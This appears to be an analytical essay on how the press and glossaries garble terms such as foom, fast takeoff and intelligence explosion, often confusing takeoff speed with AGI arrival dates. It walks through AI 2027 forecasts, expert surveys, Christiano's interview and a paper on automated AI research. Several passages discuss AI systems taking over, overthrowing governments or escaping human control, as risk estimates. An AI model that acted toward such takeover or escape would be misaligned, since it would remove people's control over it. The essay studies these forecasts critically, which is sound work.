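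TIME's glossary mistakenly gave "singularity" and "recursive self improvement" (RSI) as other names for an intelligence explosion. In 2026, Evan Hubinger told TIME that RSI was already happening in a broad sense. A reader who then looked up the term in the magazine's glossary would have concluded that an intelligence explosion had begun.

*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is an explainer from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from AI. It opens by listing "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for machine intelligence surpassing human intelligence. This definition describes a milestone without specifying how quickly AI reaches it. Under it, someone who expected machines to surpass people in 2090 after a century of small gains would be predicting a fast takeoff.

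Hastings-Woodhouse corrected this later in the article, pointing out that AI could overtake people gradually, one ability after another, without any explosion. The term implied "something extra", a trigger at a particular point followed by very rapid growth. The article then cited an estimate that AI would take less than a year to go from human level at AI research to vastly superhuman, and discussed the arrival date in a separate section. It added that superintelligent AI could be dangerous even without rapid self-improvement. The full article gave a good account of the idea, but the first sentence alone would have left a reader with the date misreading.

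The correction goes slightly too far in requiring a sudden trigger. Hastings-Woodhouse presented Paul Christiano's slow ramp-up as an alternative to an intelligence explosion, but AISafety.info reports that Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" even though he predicts a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff is compatible with an intelligence explosion because growth can start gradually and still become extremely fast.

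Specialist sources also merge these terms. According to CeSIA's textbook, people often use "fast takeoff", "hard takeoff" and "FOOM" interchangeably, and AISafety.info calls "FOOM" more or less a synonym of "hard takeoff". The LessWrong Wiki goes further and gives "AI FOOM" as a casual name for AI takeoff in general, which would include even a takeoff lasting decades. CNET's list of synonyms therefore matched specialist usage, and only the definition after it was wrong.

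Merging terms can still hide a disagreement. *AI terminology* treats "fast take-off", "FOOM" and "intelligence explosion" as the same thing, and in its entry on RSI an improved AI could instantly share its new intelligence with systems around the world. Yudkowsky, whose term "foom" the glossary uses, thought the opposite, that AI systems would find it hard to share what they learned. This was one of his main reasons for expecting a foom to be local, with a single AI pulling ahead.

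### Invented origins

Chatbots are a new source of false word histories. In the comments on the forum post *Anti-FOOM*, one reader warned that GPT-4 was "making things up" about the origin of "foom", which was in use before the book in question came out. The reader was not sure that Yudkowsky had coined the word.

Getting the origin of "foom" wrong does less damage than getting its definition wrong, since readers can credit the wrong person and still know what the word means. But crediting Yudkowsky alone makes his definition look like the official one, although Hanson was soon using the word in a different sense.

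### Better definitions, and why they still disagree

The clearest explanation in the general press came from The Economist's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* (June 2026). It described recursive self-improvement as a loop in which each version of a model produces a better one, and said some people think this would lead "in short order" to a superintelligent AI, "a 'fast take-off'". It also correctly explained "going foom" as a sound effect.

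The Economist then turned to the fear that superintelligence would be beyond human control and that humanity's fate would pass to the machines once RSI began. CNET's definition of "foom" is similar, but The Economist attributed this fear to "AI doomers" and kept it out of its own definition. The next sentence added that a self-improving AI would probably face speed limits, at least at first. The limits given later in the article included the time it takes to build data centres, competition from paying customers for the same chips, and the difficulty of training AI on tasks where a computer can't check the answer.

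"In short order" is vague, but other glossaries give timescales. In *AI terminology*, a fast takeoff from AGI to superintelligence takes "perhaps days or months". In *Fast Takeoff*, an entry in Envisioning's online vocabulary of technology terms, the same transition could take hours, days or weeks. Both definitions include a start, an end, a duration and a mechanism, so their meaning is clear. But a six-month takeoff would count as fast under the first definition and not the second. Bostrom's limit, a matter of days, is stricter than either.

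In *AI Slow vs. Fast Takeoff, Defined*, the commentator daveshap counts rapid improvement in AI models as a fast takeoff "even though it plays out over the next 3 years", because, he argues, no technology has ever improved so quickly. He measures from the present rather than from the arrival of AGI, so his three years include time that most other definitions would count as part of the period before takeoff.

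The table compares six of the definitions. A dash means that the definition leaves that part out.

| Source | Term | Start | End | Duration | Mechanism | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan and Skillings (CNET) | Foom | AGI | – | – | – | Perhaps too late to save humanity |
| TIME | Intelligence explosion | A certain level of intelligence | – | "Rapidly" | AI controls its own training | Often loss of control or extinction |
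| Hastings-Woodhouse | Intelligence explosion | AI beats top researchers at improving AI | Superintelligence | Under a year, by one estimate | Automated AI research | No way back if humans lose control |
| Scribner (Axios) | RSI | – | – | – | AI builds better versions of itself | Could be harder to control |
| The Economist | Fast take-off | RSI begins | Superintelligence | "In short order" | RSI | Loss of control, as a fear some people hold |
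| *AI terminology* | Fast take-off | AGI | Superintelligence | Days or months | RSI | Possibly irreversible change |

Scribner's definition doesn't give a duration, which is not a fault because a process like recursive self-improvement (RSI) doesn't need one. CNET's definition of foom also leaves out the duration, but it should include one because "fast" is in one of the names CNET gives for foom.

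*What is an intelligence explosion?* defines takeoff speed as how quickly AI will go from matching people to surpassing them, and gives it a separate entry from the intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement. The page also says that people now use "intelligence explosion" much less often than they used to, which no longer fits the press coverage of 2025 and 2026.

Some glossaries also warn that the terms are unsettled. Zeteo said that many of its nine terms had no universally agreed definition. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines human-level AI as matching people in virtually every domain of interest, then notes that people use the term ambiguously. A one-sentence warning like this gives readers a reason to check which definition a forecast uses.

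### Testing what readers understand

Comparing definitions can show which ones are wrong, but not what readers learn from them. People may believe that a fast takeoff means doom before they read a glossary, or they may soon forget the entry.

In a 2023 AI Impacts survey cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, 53% of the machine-learning researchers asked about an intelligence explosion thought it at least 50% likely. The survey described it as a feedback loop in which AI does most research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Someone who had learned the term from an account of AI becoming superintelligent in a few days could badly misunderstand the claim that most researchers think an intelligence explosion is likely.

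A randomized experiment could test the glossary entries. One group would read CNET's definition of foom, another would read the 17-word replacement suggested above, and a third would read neither. Everyone would then explain "fast takeoff" in their own words, before any multiple-choice questions could give them hints.

Participants would then see two forecasts, one with AGI arriving early and a takeoff of several years, the other with AGI arriving late and a takeoff of a few weeks. They would say which forecaster expected the faster takeoff and which expected AGI sooner. Choosing the first forecaster for both would suggest the date misreading. To test for the overnight misreading, the researchers could ask for the longest takeoff that would still count as fast. Finally, they would ask whether a fast takeoff could end well. If CNET's wording misleads people, its readers should answer "no"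 more often than the other two groups.

The experiment would need only about 1,200 people, with nearly 400 in each of three groups. If 50% of one group and 60% of another answered a question correctly, a study of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The participants should be ordinary news readers, because people who comment on AI forums have usually seen the terms before.

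## Takeoff speed reported as an arrival date

Some forecasters give a date for AGI and a separate estimate of how fast AI will improve around that time. Comparing their forecasts with the press coverage is the most direct way to test whether reporters mistake takeoff speed for an arrival date. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, reporters seldom did. They usually started from a real forecast date, left out the speed, and made mistakes about whose date it was, how sure the forecaster was, and what was supposed to happen then.

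### What researchers asked the experts

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive and how fast AI would develop. They defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median estimate was a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

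A 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), set a higher bar. HLMI now had to be better than people at every task, and cheaper. The survey also had a separate set of questions about an intelligence explosion. Researchers repeated these in 2022 and 2023, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the median answers:

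| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How likely is the argument for an intelligence explosion to be broadly correct? | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| How likely is AI to be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI? | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| How likely is this 30 years after HLMI? | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The last two questions are about takeoff speed, because they count from HLMI, whenever that arrives. The median date for HLMI in the 2023 survey was 2047. So a typical respondent thought HLMI was about two decades away and that vastly superhuman AI would probably follow more than two but less than thirty years later. These views are closest to the "late and slow" corner of Altman's table. This summary is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, and fewer than 300 people answered each of the explosion questions in 2023.

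The same group gave the explosion argument about even odds but gave vastly superhuman AI within two years only a 10% chance. These answers are compatible, because the argument was only that AI doing nearly all research would speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Someone could accept this and still expect the speedup to take five or ten years to produce a superintelligence. The paper's summary was that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it "substantial credence".

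Later, Sarma and colleagues cited the survey's dates, while Hastings-Woodhouse cited the 53% who thought an intelligence explosion at least as likely as not. Both were accurate, but a reader who saw both numbers might conclude that half of the experts expected an intelligence explosion in 2047, even though the survey's question about an explosion assumed that HLMI already existed.

The experts' dates may also be too late. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to expect AGI earlier than the surveys suggest, but they are much weaker evidence about takeoff speed,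 because AI can beat forecasts for years before AGI and then improve either quickly or slowly.

### A scenario named after a year

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team had not found good scenarios that tried to play the future all the way through. *AI 2027* therefore gives months as well as years. An AI better than any human programmer arrives in March 2027, one better than any human AI researcher by September, and superintelligence around the end of the year.

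The scenario contains a claim about date, 2027, and a claim about speed, less than a year from automated programming to superintelligence. Either claim could be wrong even if the other is right.

Even in April 2025, the authors' median date for AGI (the date by which they thought it was as likely as not) wasn't 2027. Scott Alexander wrote in his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

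The most likely year (the mode) can come well before the median if the forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. "AGI in 2027" and "AGI by 2029" would both be fair summaries of this forecast, but a reporter who saw the first and later the second might think the forecaster had changed their mind.

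### The "delayed" apocalypse

Something like this happened around the start of 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc reported that an expert who once predicted that AI "Would End Humanity in 2027" was changing his timeline, and the Independent and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. The team listed these headlines in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and complained of "substantial errors".

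The first complaint was that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident about 2027. The second was that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the mode of the old forecast with the new model's result under median settings, so part of the "delay" came from switching statistics. Those four also treated the default result on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view. That result used the settings of Lifland, who expected AGI several years later than Kokotajlo did.

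These errors could add up to a much larger delay than either forecaster had made. Here are some of the medians for AGI that Lifland reconstructed from earlier statements by the two of them:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
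| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between the scenario's publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Counting from the 2027 in the title to Lifland's January 2035 would give a delay of seven or eight years, but neither median had moved that far. The table also shows that Kokotajlo's median had moved about four decades earlier since 2018, far more than the recent delay, although the 2070 figure is a rough guess based on his having once given a 30% chance by 2040.

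The headlines also confused a milestone in AI development with a possible result of it, a problem that is not on the team's list. CNET's definition of "foom" does the same. The revised dates were for milestones such as automated programming and AGI, but all four headlines were about the end of humanity or a "doom timeline". A reader could reasonably have concluded that the team had predicted human extinction in 2027 and then changed the prediction to a later date.

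The reporters were covering forecasts about dates, so they didn't quite mistake takeoff speed for an arrival date, but they left takeoff speed out of their articles. The team wrote that takeoff is "at least as important to forecast, despite getting far less attention", and then discussed mainly dates because the articles had.

The team shared the blame for some of the confusion. It put a year in the title and admitted that it had not reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. In November 2025, seven months after publication, it added a note to the scenario saying that 2027 had been the mode and that the medians were later. Its list of "AGI" medians also mixes several milestones. Kokotajlo's entry for November 2020 is for a "point of no return", the one for November 2023 is for the automation of remote jobs, and the one for April 2025 is Alexander's figure for the intelligence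 explosion. Reporters can hardly be expected to distinguish AGI from an intelligence explosion when the forecasters list them together.

### How the date and the speed moved separately

The team measures takeoff from an earlier point than the definition used here does. Its usual starting point is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The team's version of AGI is "top-expert-dominating AI", which beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task. This comes later, so part of what the team calls takeoff happens before AGI.

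In January 2026, Lifland adjusted the model's results. He expected the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model predicted, because he thought the model might be missing something, and AGI about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out AI's help in designing chips and automating the wider economy. Together these adjustments cut about three years from the gap between the two milestones, so Lifland expected a later start but a faster takeoff than the model predicted.

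A month later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario fits into 2027 would start nearly a year late and take about 18 months instead of 12, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. This was not their full forecast, because they also expected slower growth in computing power and staff to hold progress back and AI's own contribution to research to speed it up. In July they raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

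Meanwhile, the forecast dates had started moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of the year. AI agents had improved at programming faster than the team expected.

The clearest example of date and speed changing separately is *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), which moved its expected dates slightly earlier but modelled a somewhat slower takeoff. The takeoff slowed because the new model included a step the old one had skipped. When researchers find a better training method, a company still has to train a new AI with it before that AI can help find the next improvement. This delays every round of the feedback loop, and the delays matter most once the loop produces much of the progress.

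Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, set direct limits on how long the takeoff could last. Because AI might help build hardware, he capped the time from automated coder to AGI at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, with an equal chance for each of the four options. He also gave a 25% chance to a minimum of six months, in case some stage of research can't be hurried. None of these limits depends on when the automated coder arrives.

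In August, a headline that the team now expected AI "sooner" and a headline that it expected a "slower takeoff" would both have been correct. A reader who took "slow" to mean "late" would have thought they contradicted each other.

### The forecast of November 2026

The team's latest forecast moved the dates much earlier. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AGI, meaning AI that outperforms top human experts, would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had given the superhuman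 researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

The main reason was METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. The team calculated that AI alone was speeding progress up by a factor of about 1.7, which was five months ahead of the 2027 scenario on this one measure. In August, even the most aggressive version of the team's model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Such a big surprise within three months suggests that the earlier forecast was overconfident, and it is a reason to be cautious about the new dates too.

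In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also thought many of the forecasters were catching up with evidence they should have accounted for months earlier.

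The November post reports that AI progress has become faster and concludes that AGI is coming sooner. That inference is sound, because the rate of progress before AGI affects when AGI arrives. Takeoff speed is the rate of progress after AGI, or at least later in the process. Reporters can easily confuse the two because people call both "the speed of AI progress".

The post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", makes the problem worse by assigning one year to a process that may begin in one year and end in another. The post's forecasts are more careful. If a superhuman researcher arrived in October 2027, AGI in 2028 and superintelligence later still, the main forecast would be right even though much of the explosion would come after 2027.

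### "As soon as next year"

On 19 November 2026, the military news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) under the headline "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". The line beneath it explained that AI was speeding up research, "potentially creating a runaway loop". The headline gives a possible arrival date, but neither line includes an estimate of how long the runaway loop would take.

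Experts had in fact been giving dates that month. Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, has a summary), and Patel had interviewed Paul Christiano eleven days earlier. Their forecasts differ in milestone, period and condition:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Estimate | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
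| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AGI (top-expert-dominating AI) | 35–65% before 2028 | No deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | No collective action to slow AI |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year | No slowdown |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any expert | Over 50% before 2029 | None stated |
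| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |

"May arrive as soon as next year" fairly describes a one-in-three chance, and the headline's date comes from a forecast of arrival, not takeoff speed. "Experts say" implies slightly too much agreement, though, since Erdil's median for full automation was 2040.

Patel's summary of the debate shows how shortening a forecast can make it sound more certain. Patel writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year, but the project's post, written two and a half weeks earlier, gives a range centred on even odds for AGI by then. Superintelligence is a harder milestone than AGI, so it should be no more likely by the same date. Kokotajlo may be at the top of his team's range, or may have changed his mind again, but readers of the summary would not learn that the published odds for AGI were close to even.

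The question that divided Kokotajlo and Erdil also combines the two things the surveys had separated. Erdil's 20% is the probability that an intelligence explosion will happen and that it will happen before 2029. The other 80% presumably includes both an explosion in the 2030s or later and AI that passes human experts without one. A reporter can't tell from the 20% how much of Erdil's doubt is about the date and how much is about the explosion.

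### What Christiano changed

Most accounts of the subject associate Christiano with "slow takeoff", so his warnings in 2026 were bound to look like a change of mind. In September, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI "would take off relatively gradually and be made safe", then quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

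Of this coverage, Semafor's sentence comes closest to mistaking takeoff speed for an arrival date. It contrasts "gradually", which describes how AI develops, with "very near term", which describes when. The two conflict only if a gradual takeoff must be distant, and Christiano had argued nearly the reverse in 2018, when he wrote that a slow takeoff would bring AI's large effects sooner. The sentence's other contrast, between AI being made safe and people losing control of it, is real. Semafor was accurate about each part, and a reader who already knew what "gradual" meant would not have been misled.

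Two months later, Christiano explained his worries more clearly in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He said that AI could be much better than humans at almost everything within a year, and gave superintelligence "maybe a 1/3 chance" over that period if nobody slowed down. He described an intelligence explosion in which AI does more and more AI research and people might become unable to control the systems they are building. He also wanted companies to stop improving their training methods until they could protect those methods from theft.

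Most of that picture is old. Christiano had long thought an intelligence explosion very likely, and his "slow" takeoff always ended in extremely fast growth. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz thought the world Christiano described was remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016, "except for the timing".

The speed arguably changed too. Christiano had expected weaker AI to transform nearly everything before anyone built a very powerful AGI. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, there is little time left for that. By his own test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. If growth stayed ordinary until superintelligence arrived and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast.

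But the takeoff could still be slow if the economy took a while to respond. Suppose output grows by 3% in both 2026 and 2027, by 30% in 2028 and by 50% in 2029, then doubles in 2030. Output would have slightly more than doubled over the four years before 2030, so the takeoff would be "slow" by Christiano's definition, even with superintelligence in 2027. If his warning is right, a fast takeoff is more likely but not certain, and he gave it no new label in the interview.

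Christiano said there was little chance of making the transition "in a way that looks smooth". He was explaining why people would probably have to slow the process down, because so many things would go wrong if superintelligence arrived within a year. The politics could be rough even if AI progress followed a smooth curve. A journalist who knew Arnold's proposal to replace "slow" with "smooth" could easily misread the remark as Christiano giving up on a slow takeoff.

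Christiano's new one-in-three estimate, for superintelligence within a year, is also easy to confuse with one he made years earlier, when he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. The two figures match by coincidence.

### Takeoff and takeover

"Takeoff" and "takeover" are easy to confuse in a story about Christiano, because the words look similar and a takeoff could lead to a takeover. In a takeover, AI systems seize power from people, which need not happen in a takeoff. Patel asked Christiano about takeover separately, and he answered that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He put it at significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, without precautions that substantially slowed them.

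The best news account of the interview, Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, gave the takeover risk and the chance of superintelligence as separate figures, attached the right condition to each, and reported that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen rather than for OpenAI. The headline is slightly firmer than what Christiano said, since he was choosing between 10% and 1% rather than giving a precise estimate. It also leads with his seat on OpenAI's board, but the line below it corrects any impression that the board agreed with him.

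The 10% allows for the possibility that developers slow down, but the one-in-three assumes that they don't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about a third, but this isn't the chance that superintelligence would take over. Mowshowitz's summary of Christiano's position gives a 50% chance of disaster, with no one-year limit, if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

Patel's title for the interview had Christiano warning that "We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government". Both the title and the one-in-three estimate are about whether an AI will be able to overthrow a government. A retelling that dropped "can" would present one in three as the chance that an AI does so, which is more than three times the risk Christiano gave.

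In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz lists some of the things people may be counting down to when they talk about AI timelines:

- an AI with particular abilities
- some effect in the physical world
- a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer make a practical difference
- AI doing AI research with humans functionally out of the loop
- a takeover that everyone can see
- everybody's death

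The point of no return could come months or years before a visible takeover, or without one. Mowshowitz says that AI doing its own research has "taken over" the work, so even in a careful list, nearly the same phrase is used for automating a job and for seizing power.

### Do readers mainly need the date?

An editor could defend leaving out takeoff speed. If AGI may arrive next year, people deciding on a career, a pension or a vote want to know that first, and the difference between a six-month takeoff and a three-year one can wait. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also reason from the date, arguing in their November post that it is urgent to pause or slow frontier AI development now because a superhuman researcher may arrive in 2027.

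Takeoff speed is also harder to know. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander wrote that takeoff could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical", and that even the AI Futures Project had low confidence in its models of it. Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, the best-known fast-takeoff scenario, with Alexander, but would like people to rely less on the idea. *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* calls "fast" and "slow" takeoff very unclear concepts, so it is understandable that a newspaper would avoid the terms.

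This is a good defence of putting the date first, but a weaker one of giving only the date, because readers can't tell from the date alone how much warning they will get. If the takeoff is short, governments have to prepare before AGI exists, and a two-year delay gives them two more years to do so. Readers of the January 2026 headlines about a "delay" could have felt safer without knowing whether the forecasters expected a short or long takeoff.

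The defence also does not cover using a speed word for a date. The AI Futures Project became known for thinking "AI will be fast", while *AI as Normal Technology* became known for the view that "AI will be slow". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepted these labels as "pretty close", but separated the date from the speed. It pointed readers to one forecast for why AI would start improving itself within two to ten years, and to another for why that would produce a profound jump in ability.

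Reporters can convey takeoff speed without jargon by giving two dates. The project already publishes forecasts for the automated coder, AGI and superintelligence, so a story about one could add the next in half a sentence. Readers could then see whether a revision had moved both dates together or only widened the gap between them.

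## Fast takeoff reported as an overnight event

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), released on 28 September 2026, argued that AI might soon speed up its own development enormously. Its 22 authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known pioneers of neural networks, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Its most quotable figure, a year of AI progress in about five weeks, made it easy to report a fast takeoff as an overnight one. The news reports compared here did not describe superintelligence arriving overnight, but some readers would have seen the five-week figure without the year and a half of acceleration that comes first.

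### Years into months, under certain conditions

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a "dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress", in which advances that would otherwise take years take months or less. The definition sets no end point, though they expect this pace to produce superhuman AI quickly. In an endnote they admit a precise, measurable definition is tricky and leave it for later work.

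They focus on software, meaning better algorithms, data and training methods. A company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips depend on factories that take years to build. In the familiar feedback loop, AI systems act as a growing research workforce.

OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 of them on a task that would take a human researcher a day. That computing power could therefore do the work of 20 million researchers, if an expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current systems do. Chan and colleagues allow for this figure being ten times too high or too low, so they write of "at least millions". Thousands of people do this work at the leading companies today.

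Several things could slow the loop in which AI improves AI. Easy discoveries run out, and extra researchers duplicate one another's work. Experiments need computing power and training needs data, and the supply of either may grow too slowly. Some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take a long time. A large training run, for example, can last three months or more.

The evidence on these frictions is uneven. Chan and colleagues think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but they are undecided about computing power. The limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the biggest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do. They have no direct evidence on slow processes. This gap matters for the claim of an overnight takeoff because a company that needs a three-month training run for each new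 generation of AI can't get through several generations in a night. It might avoid that delay by improving an existing model after its main training, but it is unclear how far that can go.

They judge that a route to an explosion exists and fits the evidence so far, but that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold needed to start one.

### Where the five weeks come from

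The estimate depends on what Chan and colleagues call the "returns to research effort", or r. (This is not the r in Ord's growth equation, although 1 is the dividing line for both.) Once AI does all the research, each software improvement enlarges the research workforce but also makes the next improvement harder to find. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the larger workforce and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. An earlier analysis by Ho and Whitfill gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

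The supplementary materials average those estimates. If A is the quality of the software and c is a constant, the result is dA/dt = cA¹·³⁹, a curve that grows faster than any exponential. The first doubling takes about 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of AI training. Each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Carrying on in the same way gives these stages:

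| Doublings since full automation | Time they take | Time they would take at today's pace | Pace by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10.5 months | 13.5 months | About twice today's |
| 6 | 15 months | 27 months | 5 times today's |
| 9 | 17 months | 40.5 months | 11 times today's |

Progress reaches ten times today's pace between the eighth and ninth doublings, and Chan and colleagues round up to nine. At that pace, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

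The five weeks describe how fast AI would be improving after a run-up of about 17 months, not how long after the start anything would be complete. During the run-up, AI would make as much progress as it would in a little over three years at today's pace, with most of the speedup near the end. In the first ten months, it would get only about three months ahead of its current course.

Calculating the length of a takeoff from the equation also requires an estimate of how much progress separates full automation from superintelligence. Suppose that progress would take five years at today's pace. Under the equation, it would take about 18 months, which is within the two years Yudkowsky allowed for a foom but far too long to count as fast by Bostrom's definition.

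The calculation gives no arrival date either, because it measures time from whenever AI takes over all AI research. If that happened at the end of 2030, the tenfold pace would be reached in about May 2032. Chan and colleagues cite "tentative" extrapolations in which AI can handle months-long research projects by mid-2028, but a company could automate many such projects and still need people for other parts of the work.

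The estimate is much less certain than "five weeks" suggests. Two of the three 90% credible intervals for r extend below 1, to about 0.73 and 0.38, and with r that low, progress would never reach the tenfold pace. The third starts at 1.07. The timing also varies within the central estimates. If everything else in the equation stays the same, an r of 1.2 lengthens the run-up to about 31 months and an r of 1.9 shortens it to about nine.

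The equation also leaves out limits on computing power and data, "for simplicity". The historical figures behind r come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, which would make r too low. Economists have tested equations of this type against growth of a few percent a year, far slower than the rates here.

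### What the reports kept

Axios published Olson's (2026) *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* the same day. Olson wrote that in one scenario a year's worth of advances could occur "in a matter of weeks". Olson also reported that the authors considered an explosion far from certain, and listed computing constraints, diminishing returns, slow training runs and the difficulty of automating some tasks as possible obstacles. But Olson overstated their claim in one sentence, writing that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, when the authors had written that automation could trigger one.

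Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, a report for The Next Web, kept both "could" and "months or less". Stan also correctly reported mid-2028 as the projected date for the automation of months-long research projects, and called the extrapolations tentative.

Two Chinese articles followed in early October. 梦瑶 (2026) wrote *Hinton发了首篇RSI论文* ("Hinton publishes first RSI paper") in a chatty style for the technology outlet QbitAI. 梦瑶 opened by saying that humanity may already be on the eve of an intelligence explosion, then listed the paper's main claims, including that years of progress could be squeezed into months or less and, "in extreme cases", a year's progress into about five weeks.

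The other was DeepTech深科技's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026), whose title begins "A year of AI progress may be compressed into five weeks". It explains the estimate more fully than the other reports do. It defines r and states that the projection requires full automation and no new bottlenecks, that the pace could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, and that only then would a year's progress take five weeks. It also notes that automation had not yet crossed the threshold.

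| Source | The "if" | Duration | Caveats | Rate and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues | "Could", after full automation | Months or less; tenfold pace after about 17 months | Four frictions, wide range for r | Separate |
| Olson (Axios) | Kept, apart from one "will" | A year's advances in "a matter of weeks" | Frictions, "far from certain" | A rate without the run-up |
| Stan (The Next Web) | Kept | Months or less | "Tentative" extrapolations | Separate |
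| 梦瑶 (QbitAI) | Kept | Months or less; a year in five weeks | "In extreme cases" | A rate, with "on the eve" as a date |
| DeepTech深科技 | Kept | Tenfold in 1.5 years, then a year in five weeks | Conditions and frictions | Separate in the text, blurred in the headline |

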